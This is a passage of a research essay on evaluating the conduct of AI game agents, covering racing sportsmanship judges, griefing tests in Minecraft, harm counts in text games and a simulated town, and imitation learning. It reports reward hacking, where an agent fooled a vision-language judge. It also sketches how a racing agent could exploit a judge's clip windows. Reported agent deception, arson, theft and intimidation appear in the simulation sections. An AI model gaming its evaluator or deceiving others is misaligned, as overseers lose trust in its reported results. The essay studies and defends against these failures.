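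Ma and colleagues suggest that the agreement between people is an upper bound for the model. The real ceiling is higher, because a model could be more reliable than any one person. Suppose that each pair has an answer most people would choose, and that each person gives it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7854

so q is about 0.88. A judge that always gave the consensus answer would agree with a random person 88% of the time. By the same reasoning, the full model gave the consensus answer for about 82% of pairs, and the video-only model for 67%.

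The labels also measure more than sportsmanship, because the human judges compared whole performances and winning was part of the goal. The model could have matched many of their choices by picking the faster car. A test of sportsmanship would pair agents that finish in similar positions but treat their rivals differently.

Ma and colleagues also tested the final agents, disqualifying any that spent more time in contact with other cars, or off the track, than the worst of five newly trained Sophy agents. They ran each version of their system ten times.

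| Version | Model judge | Human feedback | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | No | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| No human feedback | Yes | No | 3 of 10 |

If human feedback made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The model judge alone clearly wasn't enough to keep the agents within the limits. But the comparison puts the model judge at a slight disadvantage, because removing the human feedback left the system with no criticism at all. In that version, a language model described the winning agent's driving for the next round, under instructions not to call any behaviour good or bad.

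Passing also doesn't mean that a steward would approve of the driving. The limits are proxy measures, and Ma and colleagues ranked each agent's 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, which could exclude some of its worst driving.

### AI stewards in 2026

Xu and colleagues asked 11 models to referee 925 clips from sports such as football, ice hockey and short-track speed skating, but not motorsport. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, answered 61.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The leading models were fairly good at identifying the players involved (up to 79%) but much worse at explaining why something was a foul (up to 53%). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

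The models' errors matter more than their average score. Gemini-3-Flash recognised 74.2% of fouls, but also reported a foul in 37.7% of clips that contained none. If an AI steward with those error rates reviewed 1,000 close encounters in a race, 50 of them fouls, it would catch about 37 fouls and accuse about 358 innocent drivers, so fewer than one accusation in ten would be right.

Leading questions increased false foul calls. When Xu and colleagues asked what type of foul a clean clip showed, Gemini-3-Flash named one 63.6% of the time with neutral wording and 76.8% with suggestive wording, even though "no foul" was an option. A prompt for a racing judge should therefore ask whether anyone was to blame before asking who.

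Adding sound raised Gemini-3-Flash's overall score from 60.6% to 76.5%, but sound would probably help a racing judge less. Xu and colleagues found their clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so the commentator may often have told the model the answer. A replay from a private test race has no commentary, only engine noise.

Game data may be more useful than video. Low Fuel Motorsport, which organises online races, presented an AI steward in 2024 that uses game data instead of video to check when each driver braked, how hard, and whether the cars overlapped as the leader turned in. According to Box This Lap's *The Simracing AI That Watches Your Brakes Has No Mercy*, it matched earlier human verdicts only 24% of the time in its first tests. The organisers then ran it in the background for months before letting it suggest verdicts for human stewards to approve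 or reject. They want people to eventually handle only appeals and unusual cases. The developer of the racing game Le Mans Ultimate also first ran its system, LiveSteward, without letting it penalise anyone. Box This Lap gives no later accuracy figure for either system.

Studies outside racing also found that judging from data worked better than judging from images. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares agents that use websites, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 79% of the time when given a written log, 68% when given the log and moving images, and 48% when given only the images. *SWE-Game* (2026) tested ways of finding faults in games built by AI agents. Programs that checked the game's behaviour directly averaged 92.59% accuracy across working and faulty features, compared with about 78% for a model given video.

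For racing, this suggests using code to establish which car was ahead, when each driver braked and how much room was left, then having a model or a steward decide whether the driving was reasonable. Formula 1 already does something similar. TechPlugged reports that the FIA's RaceWatch software processes the evidence while human stewards keep full authority over the outcome.

### When a model judge is good enough

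Human stewards disagree with one another, so a model judge can't be expected to match all of them. A fair standard is for it to agree with each steward about as often as the other stewards do, after correcting for chance.

*PlaySuite* (2026) tested a judge this way, although the judge rated players' progress and not their conduct. Six people labelled 60 gameplay videos without knowing which AI model was playing. Their agreement was 0.624 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several judges and ordered ratings. Adding the judge model as a seventh judge lowered alpha only to 0.605. But only 6 of the 21 pairs of judges include the model, so this small drop understates the gap between the model and the people. If alpha is treated as an average over pairs, the model's agreement with a person was about 0.56, which is still respectable.

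The incidents in such a test must be new to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a model judge on a small set of software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects. Repeating a test on the same evidence doesn't reveal this problem. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) ran its judge ten times on identical gameplay and got consistent scores, but those scores could all have been wrong in the same way.

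The results should also report missed fouls and false accusations separately. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that a judge which approves nearly everything will look accurate when faults are rare. Testers of a racing judge should also swap the colours of the two cars and check that the blame follows the driver rather than the colour.

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how its verdicts are used. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which evaluates agents that make videos, found that model judges' rankings of whole systems correlated with people's rankings at up to 0.98. But the judges agreed with people on only 73.3% of single pairs of videos, and on 63% when the scores were close. A model might therefore be good enough to compare two racing agents over hundreds of incidents long before it's good enough to penalise one driver for one collision. It should only suggest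 penalties, and a steward should decide them, until it wrongly blames drivers about as rarely as stewards do.

Using a judge's verdicts as a reward is riskier still, because the agent will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained entirely on a vision-language model's verdicts about whether the agent had completed a task. The verdicts became more favorable throughout training, but the agent never completed the task and instead learned to produce scenes that the model mistook for success.

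A racing agent could do the same to a judge like the one Ma and colleagues used. Their full recordings lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge received at most the first three minutes. An agent that raced politely for one lap and rammed people afterwards would not be penalized for the ramming. An agent could also exploit the division of the recording into 15-second clips. If it braked sharply just before a cut, one clip would show it slowing down and the next would show a rival hitting it from behind, and the descriptions of the clips might not mention that it braked to cause the collision.

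Ma and colleagues' agents had little chance to discover such tricks, because the judge only chose the best of five in each round and didn't score every moment of their driving. But selection alone can let bad conduct through. Suppose that 10 of 100 saved policies drive fairly, and that a judge approves 90% of the fair ones and 10% of the rest. It will approve nine fair policies and nine unfair ones, so half of the approved policies will be unfair even though none learned to fool the judge.

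Designers can make the judge harder to exploit by choosing clips at random from the whole race, letting them overlap, and keeping a penalty for all contact alongside the judge's score. They should also have stewards watch the incidents the judge rated most highly, since any successful trick will be among them. For games that AI systems build, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* proposes a final test of whether improvement from training against one judge holds up in new scenarios, under independent checks by the game engine and in front of human reviewers. The same test would suit racing agents.

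## Griefing and norm violations in shared game worlds

A racing incident is over in seconds, and stewards can usually find it on a replay. In Minecraft, where players gather materials and build with blocks, a player may log in to find that a wall of their house disappeared three days earlier. A judge then has to work out from records who took it and whether players on that server object to it.

Three questions turn the definition of griefing into a test:

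1. Did another player's game or property suffer harm?
2. Would the harm have happened without the agent?
3. Does this community accept the act as play?

The agent is griefing if the answers are yes, no and no.

Property damage is the easiest harm to establish, because a tester can compare copies of the world saved before and after the agent plays. But an agent can spoil the game for others without changing the world, for example by standing in a doorway all evening, so the judge also needs reports from players.

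Testers need to check whether the agent caused the damage, because a Minecraft house can also burn down or lose a wall to an exploding monster when the agent isn't involved. They can load the same saved world many times, with and without the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the house loses a wall in 2 of 20 runs without the agent and in 14 of 20 with it. The agent then accounts for about 12 of the 14 losses. This comparison needs an exception for cases where two agents set fire to the same house and each fire was enough to destroy it. Both agents are responsible, even though the house would still have burned if only one of them had set a fire.

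The definition does not mention intent. Intent matters because most communities accept an honest accident, especially if whoever caused it repairs the damage.

### What a log can reveal about intent

Suppose an agent shoots an arrow that kills a neighbour's cow. If it was aiming at a zombie and the cow wandered into the way, that was an accident. If the agent can't tell cows from zombies, that was incompetence, and it will probably happen again. If the agent wanted meat and knew whose cow it was, it killed the cow intentionally, even if it had nothing against the neighbour.

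The server's log can record who killed the cow, when and with what weapon, but these details are the same in all three cases. Repeated trials can help separate them. A tester could put a house and some trees at equal distances from an agent, with the same kind of wood available from both, and ask the agent to fetch some. If it takes wood from the house in 50 of 100 trials, it either can't tell the difference or doesn't take ownership into account. The tester can then tell it who owns the house and repeat the trials. If the number drops to 2, the agent probably hadn't known. If the number stays at 50 and the agent correctly names the owner when asked, ignorance is a poor explanation for its choices.

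The messages and plans that language-model agents leave in the log are also useful evidence, but an agent can give a reason that had little to do with its choice. The motive for good behaviour can be unclear too. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a group of agents may all contribute generously because they imitate each other, share expectations, or get better treatment in return. An agent that leaves houses alone only because its neighbours do may start taking wood from them when a thief moves in.

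### Leaving a Minecraft village unharmed

BASALT was a competition for agents that perform Minecraft tasks, held in 2021 and 2022. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) explains that the organisers chose tasks whose reward functions they expected to be hard to write. Two of the four tasks take place in villages that the game generates and fills with computer-controlled villagers. In one, the agent has five minutes to build a pen beside a house and lure two animals of the same kind into it. In the other, it has 12 minutes to build a new house in the style of the village.

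The pen task in MineRL, the software that runs these environments, includes the instruction "Do not harm villagers or existing village structures in the process." The 2022 instructions for both tasks gave examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They also allowed some destructive acts, such as reshaping the land around a house or killing an unwanted animal that had strayed into the new pen. The organisers decided what was acceptable because a generated village has no community of players to ask.

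Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published 3,049 comparisons of players attempting the four tasks in *BEDD*. The players were 13 competition entries, an agent trained by behaviour cloning, an agent that acted at random, and two of the researchers. Sixty-five crowd workers who had passed a short test of Minecraft knowledge judged them. For each comparison, a worker watched videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting place.

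For the village tasks, the judges answered "Did the player harm the village?" separately for each of the two players in a comparison. The 914 comparisons for the pen and 731 for the house therefore gave about 3,290 judgements about harm. The judges did not have to say how serious the harm was or whether it looked deliberate. They were not asked about harm in the other two tasks, finding a cave and making a waterfall.

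Milani and colleagues report that no machine-learning agent outperformed the humans on any of the factors they compared, including harm. They plot the harm scores but don't give figures in the text. They say the random agent should score poorly on everything except avoiding harm. An agent that wanders aimlessly is unlikely to dismantle a farm, so its harmlessness is not evidence of respect for property.

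The harm scores therefore have to be read alongside success at the task. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores, which come from the judges' choices of the better player overall:

| Player | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.46 and 2.52 | 2.34 and 2.28 |
| GoUp, the winning entry | 0.28 | 1.11 |
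| Behaviour cloning | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The behaviour-cloning agent performed far worse than the humans on both tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had reported little progress on the house task the year before, with every entry scoring between −0.12 and 0.18. These results are weak evidence about whether imitation teaches agents to respect property, because an agent that rarely gets as far as building a house seldom has to choose whether to clear a neighbour's garden for it.

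Harm per completed task would be a better measure than harm per attempt. Suppose an agent harms the village in 4 of 100 attempts to build a house, and finishes five houses, doing harm while building three of them. A person does harm in 9 of 100 attempts and finishes 90 houses, doing harm while building nine of them. The agent has the lower rate of harm per attempt (4% against 9%) but the higher rate per finished house (60% against 10%).

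The judges may also have missed some harm. They took 375 seconds on average to compare two videos of the house task, while human demonstrations of that task averaged 391 seconds each. If the videos were of similar length, many judges must have skipped parts or sped them up. The videos also show only what the player saw, so a fire that spread behind the player would not appear. A log of broken blocks and injured villagers would include events that the judges skipped or that happened out of view, and the judges could then decide which entries counted as harm.

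### Counting harm in text games

MACHIAVELLI is an earlier attempt to count harm automatically. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks the next action from a list. *BELLS* (2024) reports 572,322 scenes, each annotated for ethical violations. A program can therefore add up the violations along an agent's path without anyone rereading the story.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of these games, chosen because they covered the most kinds of violation. Violations in the harm columns are relative to the random agent's, which are set at 100.

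| Agent | Game points | Stealing | Killing | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning for points | 29.7 | 134 | 162 | 180 |
| The same, with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 105 | 102 | 113 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8 | 91 | 81 | 101 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4 | 80 | 77 | 95 |

The agent trained only for points did much more harm than the random agent. A penalty during training removed most of that extra harm and lowered the score by about 7%. Sophy's collision penalties had a similar effect. The language model killed less often than the random agent but played hardly any better, so it may not have been competent enough to find the violations that earn points. The totals also cover a whole playthrough, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit violations.

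Mujtaba and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict violations from a scene and a possible action. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy across violation types and found 89.6% of the violations. Such classifiers could label scenes that nobody has annotated, although they would miss about one violation in ten.

MACHIAVELLI makes it unusually easy to test what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the same action in the same scene always leads to the same result, so a tester can return to a scene that led to a character's death, choose something else and see whether the character still dies. But these games have only one player, so nobody else can accept or reject a killing as part of the game. The benchmark therefore measures harm to fictional characters and can't identify griefing.

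Experimenters also asked for some of the harm measured with these games. *BELLS* compares an agent encouraged to act ethically with one told to do as many unethical things as possible. The second usually did more harm. This shows that the agent follows instructions, but it is only weak evidence of how the agent would treat other characters without such instructions.

### Theft and arson in a simulated town

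In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They ran five copies for up to 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents needed energy to survive and could earn and exchange credits and vote on new rules.

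One comparison is Project Sid, a 2024 experiment in which the company Altera AI placed large populations of agents in Minecraft for four hours. The agents developed specialised jobs and passed on cultural norms, including religious ones. The longer run in the simulated town provides counts of theft and destruction.

The software logged every action. A crime meant a successful punch, theft or arson, each of which had its own command. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the town. The paper gives the classifier totals, which come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read all 70,489 logged actions.

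| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes in the log | Violations flagged by the classifier | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1,018 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 600 | 15 |

The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted almost four times as long. Its ten agents averaged about 4.6 crimes each per day over 15 days. The Grok agents died out in about four days, so their rate was at least as high. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but this doesn't show good citizenship, because they failed to do what they needed to survive and were all dead within seven days.

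These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs produced similar patterns with different numbers, and they make no statistical claims about which model is best. They chose cheaper models instead of each company's strongest, and all four are now several months old.

Even a count based on logged commands can be wrong. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to the agent Flora in one place and 56 in another. The second figure is exactly double the first, so it may count each fire twice. Anyone publishing such totals should release the list of incidents and the counting rule so that others can check them.

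The classifier had larger problems. It counted failed attempts, and counted a crime again when an agent later wrote about it. Deception has no command of its own, so the researchers checked the classifier's accusations of it against records of credits, votes and actions. Of 81 accusations, they confirmed 39, found 14 false, and could not settle 17 from the records. In several of the false ones, it had flagged an agent for inventing a theft or fire that had really happened, so a server that relied on the classifier could punish a victim for reporting a griefer.

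The remaining 11 accusations came from the Claude town, where agents had openly planned to spread false claims to see how others would respond. The town had adopted rules about testing claims, and Akkil and colleagues set these cases aside because it was unclear whether a sanctioned experiment should count as a violation. The third question of the griefing test suggests that these were not violations if the agents who received the false claims had accepted such experiments as part of life in the town. A majority vote is some evidence that they had, but it is not conclusive, because agents who voted against may still have objected.

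Most of the confirmed deceptions were agents begging for credits they didn't need. In the Grok town, an agent called Mira had about 15 credits but kept announcing that it was dying and asking for one more. Because it repeated the claim over time, the researchers ruled out that it was working from an old balance. Incompetence remains possible, though, because Mira never used its credits to recharge and may not have understood that it could.

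### Retaliation, and crimes on the menu

A punch thrown in self-defence counts the same as the punch that started the fight. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora stole from Anchor and Anchor threatened Flora. The timestamps show who struck first, so a scorer can record the first blow and the response separately. The community can then decide whether the response is acceptable, and many game communities allow self-defence.

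Kade, an agent driven by Claude, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, an agent driven by Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there.

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" to mean that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further, writing that Claude-based agents adopted coercive tactics. Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, did so, and it targeted only the agent that had burned its home. Retaliation explains this at least as well as drift. Nobody had burned down Kade's house in the all-Claude town, so its clean record there did not show how it would respond to an arsonist. A tester could separate the two explanations by placing Kade among agents that steal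 from others but never from Kade. If Kade then began to steal from agents that had not harmed it, that would be much better evidence of drift.

Nobody instructed these agents to commit crimes, but the researchers gave them commands for doing so. The researchers say they included these commands to create moral dilemmas. The arson command's description called it an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". That wording forbids arson but also suggests motives for it. All five towns had the same descriptions, so the wording alone can't explain why some models used the commands and others didn't. It could still have increased the number of crimes, particularly for a model inclined to play a dramatic character.

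Minecraft players light fires with a general tool that they also use for cooking and clearing land, not with a command called "burn down a neighbour's house". To test how much the choice of commands affects arson, researchers could run the same town with a neutral command such as "set fire to an object" and compare the number of arsons.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) studies communities of agents under different value conditions, so any betrayal or power-seeking is partly a product of the values the researchers chose. GPT-5 labelled such behaviour in stretches of three simulated days. The researchers checked 30 stretches by hand and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The audit of the simulated town found far more mistakes using transaction records, which can reveal errors that someone reading the same log as the labelling model would miss.

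*TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents a plainer set of actions, including giving energy to a neighbour or taking it. The agents could also leave texts for others to find. Late in one run, these included orders to report to a certain place under threat of "decisive action". Another text warned that unauthorised collaboration would be "met with destruction". The agents came up with the wording themselves, so this is a better example of unprompted intimidation than choosing a command labelled "intimidate". The texts alone don't establish that anyone suffered. A scorer would have to check whether the agents carried out the threats or whether others changed their plans because of them. Posting a rule also doesn't make it a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

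### Scoring an agent that takes a neighbour's wood

Suppose a player asks a Minecraft agent to build a footbridge and then logs off. The agent needs 12 planks. It walks past some trees and takes the planks from the wall of another player's house. The owner is offline and has not given permission.

The same thing happens on two invented servers with different codes:

- **Building server:** Ask before taking or breaking anything another player has placed. Repair any accidental damage.
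- **Raiding server:** You may raid any house whose owner joined more than seven days ago. Leave newcomers alone.

| Question | Evidence | Building server | Raiding server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner suffer harm? | The saved worlds show 12 planks missing from the wall | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have happened without the agent? | The log names the agent, and the wall survives ten reruns without it | No | No |
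| Does the community accept it as play? | The server's code and the owner's joining date | No | Yes |
| Verdict | | Griefing | Not griefing |

The scorer shouldn't add up the answers as points, because a big enough hole in the wall could then make a permitted raid count as griefing. The size of the hole matters later, when moderators choose a penalty.

The sheet should have a separate line for accident, incompetence or intent. Taking 12 planks one after another is hardly an accident. But the agent may not have recognised the wall as someone's property, and the log doesn't show whether it did. The trial with the house and the trees would help, as would asking the agent whose planks they were.

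Changing one fact at a time shows whether the sheet gives sensible answers:

| Change to the case | Building server | Raiding server |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had told the agent to help itself | Not griefing | Not griefing |
| The owner joined yesterday | Griefing | Griefing |
| The agent broke one plank while fighting a zombie and replaced it | Not griefing | Not griefing |
| The player who wanted the bridge told the agent to use the wall | Griefing | Not griefing |

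In the last case, the player who gave the order shares the blame on the building server. A researcher should record the order too, because the agent might never have touched the wall without it. An agent that refuses such an order there gives better evidence of respect for property than one that was never given one.

The written rules may not cover everything players expect. Regulars on the raiding server might think it fair to empty a chest but petty to dismantle somebody's walls. The scorer should describe the case to several regulars without revealing that the culprit was an AI, and mark the acceptance question as unclear if they disagree. A larger server could put such cases to a vote, as League of Legends did with its Tribunal.

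The most informative test is to run the same agent many times on both servers, showing it the local code each time. A language model has probably read many complaints about griefers, so leaving the wall alone might only reflect general caution. If the agent takes the planks in 2 of 100 runs on the building server and 60 of 100 on the raiding server, the code is clearly affecting its choices. The tester can then change the owner's joining date on the raiding server from two months ago to yesterday. An agent that understands the code should go back to cutting down trees.

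## Whether imitating human players passes on their etiquette

Players demonstrate the etiquette of a server or a track every time they play, and game companies can record them by the million. An agent trained to reproduce those recordings might pick up the etiquette without anybody writing it down. The argument goes like this:

1. Most recorded players follow the etiquette.
2. A good imitator does what the recorded players do.
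3. Etiquette shows in what players do.
4. So a good imitator follows the etiquette.

Researchers hope that agents will pick up etiquette by imitating human players. In *BeTAIL*, Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a racing agent on human laps in Gran Turismo Sport. They write that an autonomous racer should drive like a human so that it is safe and predictable and follows the "written and social rules of the race". *Pixels to Play* (2025), which presents an agent that learns 3D games from recorded play, states that reinforcement learning often produces a style very different from a human's.

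The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true. The first premise includes the word "most", so a good imitator follows the etiquette only about as often as the recorded players did.

### Offenders in the recordings

Suppose 5% of recorded drivers retaliate when someone hits them. An agent that imitates them perfectly will then retaliate after 5% of hits.

This assumes one agent trained on everybody's driving. If a game instead gives each computer driver the habits of one player, 5% of those drivers will retaliate every time. On a grid with 19 such opponents, the chance that at least one always retaliates is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

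An imitator that always picks the most common response would never retaliate. But it would also copy the majority's bad habits every time. If 60% of drivers cut a particular corner, the imitator would cut it on every lap.

The obvious reply is to filter the recordings and train only on drivers with good conduct ratings. This helps only if the ratings track retaliation. Take 1,000 drivers who are each provoked once, of whom 50 retaliate, and a filter that keeps 570 of the other 950:

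| Ratings of drivers who retaliate | Retaliators kept | Imitator's retaliations per 1,000 provocations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everybody else's | 30 of 50 | 50 |
| Lower | 10 of 50 | 17 |
| Higher | 40 of 50 | 66 |

The last row is possible because a fast driver who is usually alone at the front could have an excellent rating even if he hits back hard on the rare occasions when somebody touches him.

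Ratings can also count a collision against the wrong driver. The developers of Microsoft's Forza racing games estimated in *Forza Race Regulations* (2024) that their automatic system assigned fault correctly in about 89% of collisions, up from 80% at launch. If each of 1,000 collisions had one culprit and the other driver was blamed in every error, a filter based on those rulings would keep 110 culprits and remove 110 victims.

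Discarding the recordings of drivers who were hit does further harm, because they show how a well-behaved driver reacts to a collision. A filter that keeps only drivers with no recorded incidents may leave the agent to imitate only polite drivers who were never provoked.

It would be better to filter incidents than drivers. The game's contact flag can find the 1,000 provocations, and reviewers can delete the clips that show retaliation. If they find 40 of the 50 retaliations, the remaining 10 are about 1% of the 960 clips left. The etiquette then comes partly from the reviewers, because they judge what counts as retaliation.

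Another approach is conditioning, in which the designers keep all the recordings, label each one with the driver's rating, and ask the trained agent to drive like somebody with the top rating. This preserves more examples of ordinary driving but inherits every fault in the ratings. Weaver and colleagues tried a related method that conditions an agent on a target score. The agent struggled to score well even in training. They think this was probably because outcomes in racing also depend on chance. Asking for "a race without contact" would have the same weakness, since a driver can have a clean race just because nobody hit him.

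### Forza's Drivatars

For many years, Forza's computer opponents, called Drivatars, learned from the game's players. JikGuard's *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) describes the original 2005 version. A neural network generated options for steering and throttle on each piece of track, with a confidence value for each option, and the game used the one with the highest value. The network adjusted a built-in controller that could already follow the ideal line, so a Drivatar was never purely a copy of its player.

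In 2013, Forza Motorsport 5 moved the system to Microsoft's servers, where it could learn from everyone who played online. In an interview relayed by Operation Sports, the game's director, Dan Greenawalt, gave the example of brake-checking, in which a driver brakes for no good reason in front of a car that is following closely. He explained that the system needed no definition of brake-checking. If, say, 300,000 of a million players did it, the system would learn that people do it and where. The second premise holds in this example, which is why the imitator picks up the bad habit.

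Turn 10, the studio behind Forza Motorsport, filtered the recordings. Greenawalt said the system could not even record players who drove backwards or did donuts, according to ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*. A program can recognise both much more easily than an unfair collision. Dexerto reports that the large volume of server data brought "weird inaccuracies" and that the developers had to classify and refine the data the Drivatars learned from.

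Greenawalt denied that the team had trained Drivatars to ram people. He said players often cut in front of one, slammed on the brakes and got hit. That may explain some of the complaints, but Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, a promotional article, said some opponents might use a player's car "to bounce off of in tight turns".

In 2023, Turn 10 announced in *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive* (Esaki, 2023) that Drivatars would no longer replicate the driving of a player's friends, and that the studio needed to reduce aggressive driving. The computer instead drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line, and only players' names, cars and customisations carried over. According to GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive*, Chris Esaki, the game's creative director, said on a livestream that the team had "ripped it all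 out" because if somebody drove "like a little hooligan", that behaviour showed up in other people's races.

This is the best available evidence that imitation can pass on bad conduct, since it comes from a developer explaining why he abandoned his own system. But Turn 10 gave no collision rates, and the replacement had similar problems. In VGC's *Turn 10 addresses complaints about Forza Motorsport progression, AI and race regulations*, the studio named "overly aggressive AI" as a top priority for early 2024. Turn 10's *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) explains that cars could collide or run off the track when they left their trained line in traffic. The studio then trained them on several lines at once. Poor driving in traffic caused those collisions, rather than copying rude players, and it may have caused some of the earlier ones too. A player in the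 forum thread *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?* claimed that a setting meant to limit aggression made the cars ignore everybody else and drive into them.

In May 2026, a Drivatar named "bowie knife99" became notorious in Playground Games' Forza Horizon 6. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* collected players' complaints that the Drivatar rammed them and clips of players ramming it in revenge. Accounts differ on whether it copies a real player's driving. 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* describes it as a mimic, while an unsigned summary in Game Industry Library says the game's Drivatars only borrow players' names and liveries. If the summary is right, the case is not evidence about imitation.

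The clips also don't show that bowie knife99 is worse than other Drivatars, because people are more likely to share a crash once the Drivatar that caused it is famous. Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reported wider complaints about fast and aggressive Drivatars, which the studio was investigating. A later patch fixed an unspecified problem with how Drivatars behaved at race starts, according to PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*. If the game did learn from its players, the revenge attacks would also have become training data.

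### Whose etiquette the agent copies

Collecting more recordings often means collecting them from more communities. In Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*, Greenawalt said that Turn 10 had pulled millions of data points from Forza 5 and Forza Horizon 2 into Forza 6. Forza Horizon 2 takes place in open country, where driving across a field is fine, and Xbox Wire says its Drivatars placed more emphasis on aggression and a willingness to take shortcuts. Forza 6 is about circuit racing, where cutting across a field is cheating.

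*NitroGen* (2026) presents an agent that imitates players in internet videos of hundreds of games. It takes no instructions in words, so nobody can tell it which server's etiquette applies, and it must rely on what is on the screen. Two Minecraft servers can look identical even if their etiquette differs. Suppose players take wood from houses in 2% of opportunities on a building server and 60% on a raiding server. An imitator trained equally on both, with no way to tell them apart, would take it in 31% of opportunities on each, far more often than players do on the first server and about half as often as they do on the second.

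Some agents learn by imitating a scripted player instead of people. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent writes a game and a scripted player for it, and the trained agent clones the script's successful runs. Those recordings include courteous play only if the script includes it or the test of success requires it.

### Rare situations and imperfect copies

An agent can imitate well on average and still fail to learn etiquette, because the moments that test it are rare. Suppose a company records 10,000 two-minute laps, and somebody deliberately hits another car once every 200 laps. That gives 50 hits, and the driver who was hit retaliates after two or three of them. If each reaction lasts two seconds, the 50 reactions take up 100 of the 1.2 million recorded seconds, or less than 0.01%. The agent could get every reaction wrong without noticeably lowering its average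 accuracy.

Larger datasets help. Ten times as many laps would contain about 500 provocations, enough to learn how drivers typically react, but 5% of drivers would still retaliate.

Some imitators also average different good choices into a bad one. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a slow car 2 m to its left and half pass 2 m to its right. An agent that predicts their average position drives into the back of the slow car. For simplicity, Weaver and colleagues used a network that outputs a single action, although the original design could represent several alternatives. A single output is much safer on an empty track than in traffic.

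Memory also limits what an agent can copy. A driver who gains a place by bumping somebody may give it back a few corners later. When it drove, Weaver and colleagues' network took as input the last five steps of a tenth of a second each, or half a second in total. By the next corner, an agent with that little memory has no record of the bump, so it can't give the place back in response, or retaliate if it was the one bumped.

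The best-known problem with behaviour cloning is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the agent into a situation that no human showed it, where it makes a bigger one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound:

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the average chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters.

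The square comes from the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the first step. The chance of an error there is then Tε, and that one error can spoil all T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is Tε × T, or T²ε.

Suppose an encounter between two cars lasts ten seconds, the agent makes ten decisions a second, and one decision in 1,000 differs from the expert's. Then T is 100, and the agent could take up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 more bad steps than the expert. If the encounter lasts 20 seconds, it could take up to 40 more. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Over 500 seconds, the bound is 25,000 bad steps, but the agent takes only 5,000 steps in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and an agent that recovers quickly from its mistakes will do far better.

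In Ross and colleagues' Super Mario Bros. example, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the imitator never learned what to do when it was right up against one and often got stuck there. Recordings of courteous racing drivers have the same gap. These drivers back out of a doubtful pass well before the corner, so they never show how to behave when they are already alongside with too little room. An imitator that arrives half a second late is in that position and may hit the other car, even though no recorded driver did anything rude.

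Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

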